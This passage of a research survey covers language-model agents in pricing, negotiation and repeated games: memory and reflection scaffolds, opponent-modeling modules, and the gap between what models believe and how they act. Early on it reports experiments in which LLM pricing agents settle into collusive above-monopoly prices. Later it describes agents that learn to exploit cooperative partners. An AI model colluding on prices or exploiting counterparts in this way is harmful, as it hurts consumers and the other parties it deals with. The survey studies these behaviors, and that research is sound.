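Fish and colleagues also tested whether the content of an agent's plans affects the price it sets. They restarted the GPT-4 simulations from an earlier period, replaced one agent's plans with a single sentence, emptied its insights file and had it choose a price again. Sentences about avoiding a price war raised the price by 0.039 on average, and sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038. Each change is a little under 5% of a monopolist's markup. Emptying the insights file could also have changed prices, but they did this in both experiments, so it can't explain why prices moved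 in opposite directions.

Sentences about avoiding a price war raised prices more among agents whose instructions mentioned that a lower price sells more (by 0.058) than among those whose instructions stressed profit (by 0.020). The second group already tended to keep prices high, so the new plan had less room to raise them. On its own, GPT-4 mentioned price wars in only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in its plans, so these experiments are better evidence of what a plan can do than of why prices were high in the original runs.

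Cahyono reused the two-file design in a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna. Three of five markets settled into collusion, and the other two stayed above the monopoly price. When Cahyono replaced a firm with a fresh agent that had no notes, the new agent opened near the highest price its prompt allowed. Prices rose, which ended the collusion without restoring competition. Removing an agent's notes therefore doesn't necessarily make it more competitive.

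In a second pilot, five sellers traded with five buyers every hour, and all the sellers asked the same price. After Cahyono wiped the sellers' memory and chat, they kept asking that price for all ten remaining hours because they could read past trades in the public record and matched them.

### Better notes and better deals

A model can bargain more actively and reach more agreements without getting better deals. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026), agents bargained over several items that each side valued differently. Before making an offer, an agent had to state what it would concede and what it wanted in return. The individual turns looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. Opening offers influenced the results much more than the items' values did.

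*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) measured what happened after a deal. Six countries negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's trade over five simulated years, with an agent controlling three countries and its opponent controlling the other three. The code checks whether a signed deal is feasible and then calculates how much trade the exporters can deliver. A country's score combines growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and its supply targets. All the language-model agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

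An agent with only a step-by-step reasoning prompt had 75% of its proposals accepted and scored 57.1. Kong and colleagues' agent, TACTIC, had 85% accepted and scored 68.8. Acceptance rate was a poor guide to the score, because some accepted proposals were infeasible and others delivered little. A simple rule-based agent scored 46.9 with only 35% accepted.

TACTIC keeps a record of past deals and ranks them by how they turned out, so a deal that delivered little ranks below one that closed a supply gap. To reflect after each settlement, the model reads its original plan, the signed terms, the trade that took place and the change in its country's position. It then decides whether the deal failed because the parties never agreed on workable terms or because workable terms delivered too little, and writes a short lesson, such as to change partner or ask for less.

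Kong and colleagues added TACTIC's components one at a time. The agent scored 51.6 with none of them, 63.9 with deal memory, opponent profiles and planning, and 68.8 after they added reflection. Reflection came last, so its 4.9-point gain was measured in an agent that already had the other components. The gain could be different in an agent without them.

To test whether lessons accumulate, they ran 20 episodes in a row against the agent with only the reasoning prompt. The table gives average scores for the first and last three episodes, over three series.

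| Agent | Episodes 1–3 | Episodes 18–20 |
|---|---|---|
| TACTIC, keeping its notes between episodes | 58.2 | 73.2 |
| TACTIC, starting afresh each episode | 58.4 | 65.2 |

The agent that kept its notes improved by 15 points, but the one that started afresh also improved by nearly 7. The second agent had nothing to learn from, so part of the first agent's gain must have another cause, such as easier later episodes or chance. The 8-point difference between the two agents at the end is a better estimate of what the notes contributed.

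Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the agent and the benchmark together, which may favor the agent. Feedback in the simulation arrives late and mixes the effects of several deals, which makes memory and reflection especially useful. Each pairing in the main comparison had only five episodes. Against a simple rule-based opponent, an agent that remembered only the current episode scored slightly higher than TACTIC (65.4 vs. 63.1).

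### Planning and self-criticism in the prisoner's dilemma

A scaffold can also have a model criticize its own plan. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, used this design in prisoner's dilemma tournaments with three small open models, Qwen3 14B, Phi-4 reasoning and Cogito 14B. Every five rounds, the model drafted a plan, criticized it and revised it. It saw all its past matches while planning but only the current match while choosing a move, so lessons from earlier opponents could affect its moves only through the plan.

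Phi-4 cooperated 21% of the time when players competed as individuals, 13% when they played only against a rival team, and 43% when they played both teammates and rivals. The planning loop ran in all three tournaments, so the differences come from the tournament structure and the goals in the prompt, and they don't show whether planning makes models more cooperative. Tonini and Galke list planning frequency among the things still to test.

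Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, compared results with and without self-criticism. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. The models either wrote a strategy once or wrote it, listed its faults and rewrote it. GPT-4o turned every strategy into a program, and the programs played each other for 1,000 rounds. The models criticized their strategies before any play, so unlike in Reflexion, they had no results to draw on.

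The table shows the first player's average points per round, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Pairing | GPT-4o, written once | GPT-4o, rewritten | Claude, written once | Claude, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive against aggressive | 1.81 | 2.20 | 1.56 | 1.87 |
| Aggressive against cooperative | 2.09 | 2.57 | 1.42 | 2.18 |
| Cooperative against aggressive | 1.55 | 2.53 | 1.41 | 2.10 |
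| Cooperative against cooperative | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 2.86 |
| Neutral against neutral | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.98 | 2.50 |

Rewriting helped the aggressive strategies most. Willis and colleagues explain that these strategies earned more because they cooperated more. Their opponents gained as well. Willis and colleagues see a danger in this, because aggressive strategies are more likely to survive when they lose less by being aggressive. The researchers also conclude that rewriting did little harm to the cooperative and neutral strategies. This is true for GPT-4o, but Claude's neutral strategies lost about half a point per round when they played each other.

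Willis and colleagues tested which attitudes would spread by simulating populations of 12 players in which the more successful were more likely to be copied. When each attitude started with four players, aggressive players took over in 14% of simulations with GPT-4o's original strategies and 19% with the rewritten ones. For Claude's strategies, the share rose from 4% to 16%. Copying at random would produce 33%, so aggression remained a disadvantage even after rewriting.

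## How does an opponent-modeling module work, and what does it gain?

With an opponent-modeling module, the scaffold prompts the model for a specific prediction or hypothesis about the other player and feeds the answer into the model's next decision. Without this prompt, a model that keeps free-form notes may not write anything useful about the other player.

### Predicting before choosing

Akata and colleagues tested the simplest module, which asks the model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, in a coordination game, the Battle of the Sexes. Two players each choose football or ballet. If they choose the same event, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. Otherwise both get nothing. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, so the researchers wrote a script that alternates between the events, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred.

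GPT-4 chose its own favorite in all ten rounds. It matched the script half the time and earned 50 points, while taking turns would have earned 85. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the script's next move, it was right from round 5 onward, and from round 3 when it saw the same game as an outside observer. When they asked it to predict the script's move before choosing its own, it began taking turns in round 5.

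The extra question about the partner may not be the whole cause. In the ordinary version, the researchers asked for a one-token answer, so GPT-4 had no room to reason before it chose. The new prompt added room to write as well as the question.

For the 2025 version of the paper, 195 people played the Battle of the Sexes and the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4, with or without the extra step. In the Battle of the Sexes, the step increased coordination and raised people's scores. In the prisoner's dilemma, it slightly increased joint cooperation but made no clear difference to people's scores.

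### Scoring hypotheses by their predictions

*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a module that also checks whether its predictions come true. The paper tests it with GPT-4 in Melting Pot, a collection of small two-dimensional worlds for studying how agents interact. In Melting Pot's version of rock-paper-scissors, two players walk around a map and collect resources that stand for the three moves. Neither player sees what the other has collected. When one player zaps the other, the game compares their collections and transfers up to 10 points from the loser to the winner.

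After each encounter, the module goes through five steps:

1. The model works out what the opponent probably played, from its own collection and the points it received.
2. The scaffold compares that move with the one each stored hypothesis predicted, and raises or lowers the hypothesis's value.
3. If no hypothesis has a high enough value, the model writes a new one, such as "the opponent always plays rock". It sees the record of play and the best earlier hypotheses while it writes.
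4. The model predicts the opponent's next move under the new hypothesis and up to five old ones.
5. The model chooses a move that beats the prediction it trusts most. Further calls and ordinary path-finding code turn this choice into steps on the map.

The value V of a hypothesis starts at 0. A correct prediction brings a reward r of 1, and a wrong one brings −1. The scaffold then moves V three tenths of the way toward the reward:

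V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V).

The module relies on a hypothesis once its value V reaches 0.7. Four correct predictions in a row raise V to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76, which passes the threshold. If the fifth prediction is wrong, V falls to 0.76 + 0.3 × (−1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.23, and the hypothesis needs three more correct predictions to reach 0.7 again.

A single miss always takes a hypothesis below the threshold of 0.7, because V can't exceed 1 and a miss from 1 leaves 0.4. This lets the module react quickly when an opponent changes strategy, but it also means that noise can push an accurate hypothesis below the threshold. Over many encounters, a hypothesis that is right with probability p has an average value of 2p − 1, so it must be right 85% of the time to average 0.7. If a partner plays tit-for-tat but sometimes defects by accident, even a perfect description of its strategy will mispredict each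 accident. The damage is limited because the model sees its best old hypotheses when it writes a new one. But until a hypothesis passes the threshold again, the module needs eight calls to the model per update instead of two, and it plans with the newest hypothesis, which may be worse than the old ones.

The score measures only whether the predictions came true. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) points out that a correct next-move prediction doesn't by itself show that a model is tracking an opponent's changing state.

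### What Hypothetical Minds gained

Cross and colleagues compared their agent, Hypothetical Minds, with three other scaffolds around GPT-4. ReAct has the model reason before it acts, Reflexion adds self-evaluation, and PlanReAct has the model write a high-level plan first. PlanReAct is the closest comparison because it is Hypothetical Minds without the opponent-modeling module. They also included OPRE, a reinforcement-learning agent with no language model. The table shows average reward per episode, with five episodes per opponent for the language-model agents.

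| Opponent | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct | Reflexion | ReAct | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock-paper-scissors** | | | | | |
| Always plays scissors | 63.8 | 14.4 | 31.0 | 29.0 | −0.3 |
| Plays whatever beats the agent's last move | 23.2 | 21.1 | −3.5 | −2.3 | −0.1 |
| Average over all nine opponents | 44.9 | 12.8 | 16.7 | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | | | | | |
| Always cooperates | 78.7 | 78.8 | 87.2 | 77.3 | 102.5 |
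| Tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 42.2 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 37.4 |
| Defects until punished, then plays tit-for-tat | 42.1 | 36.8 | 31.0 | 30.1 | 38.7 |
| Cooperates at first, then defects | 20.9 | 24.9 | 25.1 | 28.4 | 38.3 |
| Average over all ten partners | 40.8 | 37.8 | 37.7 | 39.2 | 48.8 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the module more than tripled the average reward of the same model. Hypothetical Minds had the highest average against each of the nine opponents, although its lead over PlanReAct against the opponent that counters the agent's last move is well within the margin of error. Rewards were around zero or below while the module was collecting evidence, and rose sharply as a hypothesis neared the threshold.

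In the prisoner's dilemma, Hypothetical Minds scored only three points higher than PlanReAct and less than two points higher than ReAct. Most of the gain came from partners that respond to the agent's behavior. With tit-for-tat, it cooperated more consistently and forgave some defections, which avoided the cycles of alternating retaliation that lowered the other scaffolds' scores. With partners that defect until somebody punishes them, it defected first and cooperated once they had changed. But it scored lowest of the four language-model agents against a partner that cooperates for a while and then turns to defection, because forgiveness loses points there.

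OPRE scored highest overall in the prisoner's dilemma and beat Hypothetical Minds against eight of the ten partners. Cross and colleagues attribute this partly to movement, since GPT-4 often crossed the map for resources when there were closer ones. The scores against a partner that always defects support this explanation. Defecting is the best response to such a partner, so OPRE probably earned more than Hypothetical Minds (34.5 points to 21.9) by fitting in more encounters. Rewards in this game therefore depend on navigation as well as strategy, and a low score isn't necessarily a sign of a poor opponent model.

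Cross and colleagues also tested the module's parts in rock-paper-scissors. A version that did everything in one call, without scoring any hypotheses, did worse than one that made a separate call for each step. Scoring the hypotheses improved results further, with average rewards above 10 against every opponent. Letting the model revise its best old hypotheses helped most against the opponent that counters the agent's last move, whose rule is harder to guess from scratch.

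Another version kept the scoring and revision but dropped the prompts about the opponent's strategy. It did well against adaptive opponents and poorly against fixed ones. In one example, the opponent always played rock, and the model wrote a long general plan about staying flexible and unpredictable when it only needed to play paper. This version also used a different reward and threshold, so the missing prompts may not explain the whole difference.

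Cross and colleagues also kept the scaffold and replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 or Llama-3-70B. GPT-4 did much better in every game. Llama-3-70B came second in rock-paper-scissors but fell below GPT-3.5 in the prisoner's dilemma. The module can only choose among hypotheses that the model writes, so a weaker model gives it less to choose from. This comparison doesn't include the weaker models without the module, so it doesn't show how much the module helped them.

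### A model of the opponent that another model can use

*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, presented in May 2026) used GPT-4o and a more structured description of the opponent. In one of its games, five players each choose a whole number from 1 to 100, and whoever comes closest to 80% of the average wins. If the other four choose 50, the best choice is 38. If they all reason this way and choose 38, the best choice is 29. A player wins by judging how far the others will take this reasoning.

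SOM represents each opponent's reasoning as a graph, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. At first, an arrow runs from each observable fact, such as the last round's average, straight to the opponent's choice. After each round, GPT-4o writes an explanation of what the opponent did, and a second call reduces it to a short chain, such as one from the last average to the opponent's estimate of the next average to its choice. The scaffold keeps the two intermediate steps that come up most often. To predict a move, GPT-4o works through the graph one variable at a time, with similar examples from earlier rounds in its prompt. The scaffold saves an example only when the final prediction was correct.

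This is a weaker test of the explanations than in Hypothetical Minds, which drops hypotheses that predict badly. SOM keeps an intermediate step in its graph if GPT-4o repeatedly mentions it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the "causal" links are inferred from observation and are not verified mechanisms.

In the number game, SOM won 53% of rounds on average over seven kinds of opponents. The next best scaffold, K-level reasoning, in which the model reasons about what the others think it will do, won 45%. Chain-of-thought prompting won 35%, and GPT-4o without any of these aids won 8%. Evenly matched players would each win 20% to 30%, because ties count as wins. In an auction game where players bid for water to stay alive, SOM survived for 7.8 rounds out of ten and K-level reasoning for 7.1.

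Cao and colleagues added SOM's parts one at a time in the number game. The figures match those from their games against GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting.

| Version | Average prediction error | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.0% | 4% |
| + fixed graph with direct arrows only | 30.4% | 19% |
| + intermediate steps | 27.1% | 51% |
| + removal of rare steps | 26.9% | 54% |
| + examples from earlier rounds (full SOM) | 25.3% | 61% |

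The biggest rise in wins came with the intermediate steps, although they cut prediction error by only about three points. Average error is therefore a poor guide to winning here, perhaps because the winner only has to be slightly closer than everyone else. An evaluation lasts 50 rounds, so the rise from 51% to 54% is only one or two extra wins and could easily be chance.

SOM also uses far more computation. In the number game, it processes about 97,000 tokens per game while building the graph and about 36,000 once the graph is finished, compared with 25,000 for K-level reasoning and 4,400 for GPT-4o alone. Cao and colleagues did not give the other scaffolds the same amount of computation, so some of the gain may have come from the extra computation.

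They then saved the graph and examples that GPT-4o had built while playing against GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting, and loaded them into two weaker models without further training.

| Agent | Average prediction error | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, chain-of-thought prompting | 76.1% | 7% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, GPT-4o's stored opponent model | 45.8% | 31% |
| Mixtral, chain-of-thought prompting | 95.6% | 2% |
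| Mixtral, GPT-4o's stored opponent model | 65.2% | 27% |

The stored opponent model brought both weak models to about the level expected of evenly matched players. Anyone who watched only the games might credit LLaMA-3-8B with insight into its opponent that came from a file GPT-4o wrote. The file's examples show both how to reason about the number game in general and how this opponent plays, so it is unclear how much each helped. Loading a file about a different opponent would separate the two effects. GPT-4o was also describing a copy of itself, which may be easier than describing a different model.

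### Turning a model of the opponent into a reply

*Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary software for part of its agent's work. The agent plays MicroRTS, a small war game in which each side gathers resources, builds units and attacks. Every version of the agent uses the same language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

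Xu and colleagues describe a strategy by six features, such as the number of workers, the mix of units and whether to attack or defend. Before the main test, they had 30 strategies fight each other and trained a small neural network on the 900 results to predict which of two strategies would win. During a game, code summarizes the opponent's behavior every 200 steps, and Qwen identifies the opponent's strategy in terms of the six features. The scaffold then searches all possible strategies for the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, and Qwen turns that strategy into orders using hand-written expert tips.

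| Version | Games won |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 92.5% |
| Agent updates its strategy only between games | 90.3% |
| Qwen picks the counter-strategy, without the trained network | 85.3% |
| No expert tips | 55.0% |

The tips, which explain how to carry out a strategy in this game, mattered much more than the trained network. This comparison can't show how much recognizing the opponent contributed, because every version did it. It lacks a control agent that ignores its opponent and always plays the strongest single strategy. Xu and colleagues tested fixed strategies but report an average over strong and weak ones.

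*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* describes a way to choose a reply without training a network. In repeated negotiations, one language model reads the earlier episodes and simulates the opponent. The agent drafts several possible moves, plays out the rest of the negotiation against the simulated opponent for each one, and makes the move that earned the most. When the simulator is unsure how the real opponent would respond, it is prompted to lean toward responses that favor the agent, which encourages the agent to try untested moves.

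The researchers also checked whether Gemini 2.5 Flash could adapt just by reading the history. Two copies bargained over a price for 20 episodes under each pairing of seven prompts, which gave instructions such as "cunning" or "fairness valuing". In most pairings, the average reward was about the same in the last five episodes as in the first five. No prompt was best against all the others, so a negotiator can gain by working out which kind of opponent it faces. The researchers report that simulation significantly improved rewards over repeated play.

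### When better modeling leads to exploitation

A player who wants only points should use a good opponent model to exploit some partners and cooperate with others, depending on whether the partner's future moves depend on the player's own. The table gives points per round in a long prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, excluding the opening round.

| Partner | Always cooperate | Always defect |
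|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 5 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 1.5 | 3 |
| Always defects | 0 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat or grim trigger | 3 | 1 |

Defection is the better reply to the first three partners because they don't react to it.

Finding out which kind of partner one has can be expensive. A partner that always cooperates and one that plays grim trigger look identical until somebody defects. With a 90% chance of another round, continued cooperation is worth 30 points against either of them. Defecting from now on is worth 50 points against the unconditional cooperator and 14 against grim trigger. If x is the probability that the partner is an unconditional cooperator, defecting pays when

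50x + 14(1 − x) > 30, or x > 0.44.

A careful player who thinks the chance is lower than that should never run the test, so it never learns whether it could have exploited the partner.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, November 2026) found roughly this pattern in a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. When the model played an unconditional cooperator, the average probability it gave to the correct type of opponent rose from 0.65 in the first ten rounds to about 1 in the last ten, and its probability of defecting rose from 0.60 to 0.98. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. Against tit-for-tat, it tended to cooperate when it identified the partner correctly, but it misidentified the partner in almost half of the rounds and then tended to retaliate.

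The same model identified a random opponent only 26% of the time, yet gave the best reply a probability of 0.87, because it usually defected when unsure and defection is the best reply to a random opponent. Accurate opponent modeling matters most for cooperation in such a model, which defects readily without it. A better module would presumably have the opposite effect on a model that cooperates by default, and might mainly teach it which opponents to exploit.

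Other games leave an agent less choice in how to use its predictions. In the Battle of the Sexes, predicting the partner helps both players, because neither scores unless they match. In rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is the other's loss, and an agent that exploits a weakness can be exploited in turn. In an eight-player version, Hypothetical Minds faced a group in which two thirds of the opponents played scissors and the rest switched to paper after two encounters. Rock beats the majority but loses to the minority, and the agent's average score fell below zero because of one episode in which the minority exploited it. Poker has the same trade-off. In *Readable Minds* (2026), language-model agents developed models of their opponents only when they had persistent memory, and those that did departed from game-theoretically optimal play.

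When a buyer and a seller bargain over one item, their combined gain is the buyer's budget minus the seller's cost, whatever the price. If a deal is certain, a better model of the other side can only move money from one to the other. When two agents trade several goods that they value differently, a better model can also help them find exchanges that leave both better off.

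## Why does knowing the opponent often fail to improve play?

An opponent-modeling module gives a model a better description of the other player, but the model scores points only through its moves. *Beyond Successful Play*, from October 2026, breaks the path from one to the other into steps:

history → forecast → best response → move → payoff

In each round, the player reads the record of past play, predicts the opponent's next move, works out the best reply to that prediction and plays it. The payoff then depends on the opponent's actual move. A scaffold can improve one of these steps without changing the payoff if another step fails.

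The researchers tested the steps in a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two places, left and right. The seeker gains 1 point if both players choose the same place and loses 1 if they don't. The hider's points are the reverse. If the opponent goes left with probability q, a seeker who goes left earns 2q − 1 points on average. A seeker should therefore go left when q is above 0.5, and a hider should go right.

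A small forecasting error can matter more than a large one here. If q is 0.55, a seeker who forecasts 0.45 is off by 0.1 but chooses the wrong place, while one who forecasts 0.95 is off by 0.4 and chooses correctly. Even the correct choice wins only 55% of the time. In one set of 60 recorded matches, the opponents' true probabilities were typically about 0.24 away from 0.5, so a perfect forecaster could have won at most about 74% of the rounds.

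The opponents were programs, so the researchers could look up the exact probability of each move and, for opponents that reason about the other player, what those opponents expected that player to do. A zero-order opponent learns how often the other player picks each place, a first-order opponent models such a learner, and a second-order opponent models players of both these kinds. Three others follow simpler rules, such as flipping a biased coin.

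### Inferring a belief and using one

In one test, GPT-5.4 made 54 decisions from six recorded matches. Its prompt contained either its own estimate of what the opponent expected it to do or the opponent's actual expectation.

| Belief in the prompt | Average squared error of GPT-5.4's forecast | Best move chosen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4's own estimate | 0.043 | 36 of 54 |
| The opponent's actual belief | 0.015 | 52 of 54 |

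With the correct belief, GPT-5.4 needed only one short step of reasoning to reach the answer, because a hider who expects the seeker to look left will probably go right. The test shows that GPT-5.4 can take that step.

GPT-5.4 did much worse when it had to infer the belief from the history. In 24 other matches, the researchers asked it to report the opponent's belief along with its forecast. Its forecast error was 0.059, compared with 0.064 without the belief report, a difference that could easily be chance. Its reported beliefs had an error of 0.027, more than twice the 0.013 it would have got by always answering 0.5. In a six-match pilot, the researchers also asked for deeper beliefs and kept GPT-5.4's earlier reports in its prompt. The results were mixed, and the pilot was too small to show a benefit.

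The history contained useful evidence. A predictor trained on other matches reached an error of 0.019 from the same observations, although it had the advantage of training against these kinds of opponents. GPT-5.4 could also do the calculations. When the prompt contained the opponent's exact rules and GPT-5.4's own earlier calculations, its forecast was within 0.001 of the true probability in 52 of 54 rounds. Its main difficulty seems to have been working out what kind of opponent it faced.

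A version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to forecast these opponents had the same difficulty. Its error was 0.012 when the prompt stated the opponent's type and settings, and 0.052 on the same decisions when it didn't. A scaffold can rarely supply this information in a real game.

A model can also identify its opponent too late to make much use of the information. In the prisoner's dilemma games of Chaipat and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B typically settled on its view of the opponent 29% of the way through its reasoning when it faced an unconditional defector, and 88% of the way through when it faced tit-for-tat. It chose its move at about 98% whatever the opponent, so it had little reasoning left to work out a reply to tit-for-tat.

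### A correct forecast and the wrong move

Some models predict the opponent's move but fail to act on the prediction. *Beyond Successful Play* includes a structured form in which the model states the opponent's strategy and next move, then the best reply, then its own final move. Qwen2.5-7B always played the reply it had named. A seeker only has to copy the predicted move, but in that role the model named the reply that fitted its prediction in just 394 of 1,000 decisions. As hider, it did so 959 times. Perhaps it took "best" to mean "opposite", which is correct for a hider.

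With this fault, better forecasts make play worse. Suppose that the seeker's predictions are right 70% of the time, and that it copies them 39.4% of the time whether or not they are right. It then wins

0.7 × 0.394 + 0.3 × 0.606 ≈ 46%

of rounds, compared with 50% if its predictions were no better than coin tosses.

GPT-5.4 did not have this problem in a small pilot, where its move matched its forecast in all 54 decisions. However, consistency alone doesn't ensure good play. After reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate forecasts and consistent answers, Qwen2.5-7B's answers were consistent more than 99% of the time, but its forecasts were worse than always answering 0.5, and it lost points on average.

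Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a similar gap in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played games with two moves and random payoffs against an opponent that chose each move with a fixed probability. The researchers trained a probe, a simple predictor, to estimate those probabilities from a model's internal activations. The probe was usually more accurate than the model's stated estimate.

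The models would have earned more in about 95% of games by playing the best reply to the probe's estimate. That figure counts even tiny gains, and a model that gives the worse move a 1% chance always loses a little. A better measure is how far a model's play was from optimal. Llama 3.1 70B's own play covered only 34.4% of the distance from random to optimal play, and the best reply to the probe's estimate would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

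Part of this shortfall comes from mistakes unrelated to modeling the opponent. When payoffs are independent random numbers, in about half of the games one move is better whatever the opponent does. A model that plays the other move in such a game has misread the payoffs. The models also favored the move labeled "A", even when "B" was the best reply to their own internal estimate of the opponent's move. They had to answer with a single letter, which left no room to write out the arithmetic.

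The simplest opponent-modeling scaffold puts the probe's estimate into the prompt. This changed the models' moves substantially and reduced their preference for "A", but it did not consistently raise payoffs. For the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action mostly disappeared in games with two moves but returned in games with three.

### A higher payoff without tracking the opponent

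In hide-and-seek, the structured form raised GPT-5.4's payoff against the second-order opponent by 9.0 points per 50-round match when it was the hider, or 4.5 more rounds won. As seeker, it gained 1.7 points, which could be chance. The researchers had turned GPT-5.4's reasoning off, so without the form it could not write out its reasoning before moving. The extra room to write may explain some of the gain, as in Akata and colleagues' test of predicting before choosing.

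With the same format, Qwen2.5-32B scored 26.8 fewer points a match as seeker and 31.9 fewer as hider against an opponent that plays win-stay, lose-shift. These comparisons use older runs that differed in prompts and settings as well as format, and one version of the hider's form confusingly asked for the opponent's "hiding action". The opponent's rule may explain why the losses were so large.

In this game, a win-stay, lose-shift player stays put after a win and switches sides after a loss. Suppose the hider plays this way and the seeker looks left. If the hider was on the left, it lost and moves right. If it was on the right, it won and stays there. Either way, the seeker should look right next. The same reasoning applies to a hider facing a win-stay, lose-shift seeker, so a player in either role wins every round after the first by switching sides each time, whatever happened in the previous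 round.

Without the form, Qwen2.5-72B scored exactly 48 points in each of its 20 matches against this opponent in one of the two roles, the score it would get by losing the first round and winning the other 49. Against the second-order opponent, it lost 13.0 points a match as seeker and 16.1 as hider. It may have been alternating its moves rather than modeling its opponents. If Qwen2.5-32B had a similar habit, the form could have hurt it by replacing a rule that happened to work with an analysis that didn't.

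Counting is another way to win without understanding the opponent. Against an opponent who hides on the left at random 70% of the time, a seeker who always looks left wins 70% of rounds and earns 20 points a match. A module that writes detailed theories about the opponent's intentions can't do better, so the score doesn't show whether a player is counting moves or reasoning about intentions. Reading a model's activations doesn't settle the question either. Sobotka and colleagues found that a simple predictor using only the recorded game estimated a fixed opponent's strategy almost as well as their probe, because that estimate is little more than a count of past moves.

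It is also unclear whether Hypothetical Minds gained in rock-paper-scissors from belief tracking or only from counting the opponent's moves. Its gains were large against an opponent that always played scissors, where counting would have been enough, and negligible against one that countered the agent's last move. A better test would use opponents against which counting and belief tracking lead to different moves, and would score the agent's forecasts as well as its payoffs.

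### Bargaining with a known counterpart

Negotiation has more steps than hide-and-seek, and an agent can go wrong at each of them. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang et al., May 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, in which an agent bargains over one price for up to ten rounds. The counterpart is a program with a hidden price limit, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The program alone decides what to offer, and GPT-5.2 writes its messages. The researchers tested 13 agents in 1,800 negotiations each.

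The main score is the share of the available gain that the agent captures. If a buyer would pay up to $100 and a seller would accept $60, there is $40 to divide, and a buyer who pays $70 captures 75% of it. Twelve of the agents closed more than 90% of the possible deals, but their shares ranged from 52% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, captured 19%, less than a script that conceded at a fixed rate. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate picture of its counterparts but ranked only ninth by share captured.

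Extra information could even lower an agent's earnings. Zhang and colleagues built two pairs of counterpart types. Both types in a pair followed the same pricing rules, but one sent messages that reflected its stance and the other sent neutral ones. All 13 agents captured less from the counterparts with informative messages. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and was statistically clear for nine agents. The messages never affected the counterpart's decisions, so an agent could have ignored them without losing anything. The researchers attribute the losses to agents conceding too much after friendly messages and bargaining badly under pressure.

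To find out where agents fall short, Zhang and colleagues gave them more information in two stages. They first supplied the exact probabilities of the counterpart's hidden characteristics, given the negotiation so far, and then revealed the characteristics themselves. They compared the results with a reference bargainer that calculates the best policy by working backward from the last round. The table shows how much of each model's gap to that reference closed at each stage. Some of the figures come from the paper, and the rest follow because each row adds up to 100%.

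| Model | Closed by exact probabilities | Closed by revealing the truth | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the three columns to failures of inference, remaining uncertainty, and failures of control, meaning failures to use the information well. On that reading, uncertainty is the main obstacle for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20, while GPT-4o-mini can't use even accurate information about its opponent.

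But the reference bargainer never sees the truth, only the exact probabilities that the agents received at the first stage. Claude Opus 4.7 still had 99% of its original gap when given those probabilities. Uncertainty alone can't explain the remaining gap, because the reference bargainer faced the same uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.7 beat the reference only when it had more information than the reference. The most useful comparison is therefore between the first column and the other two combined, and it suggests that all four models lost far more by using information badly than by inferring it badly. However, the reference bargainer also has the counterpart's rules for accepting offers and making concessions. The agents were never told these rules, which may explain some of what looks like poor bargaining.

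In a May 2026 experiment, Cosentino and colleagues had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. Each side had its own randomly drawn priorities. The researchers gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to neither agent, to one of them or to both, so an agent with the list had little left to infer. They ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement and scored the results on a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal deal.

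| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing only the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is well outside the margin of error and was almost identical (0.070) in a repeat of the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. The seller's loss could be due to chance, and it was smaller with DeepSeek-R1. The scores appear to cover only completed deals. If each failed negotiation counts as 0, informing the seller barely changes the buyer's average (0.57 to 0.56) and lowers the seller's from 0.39 to 0.31.

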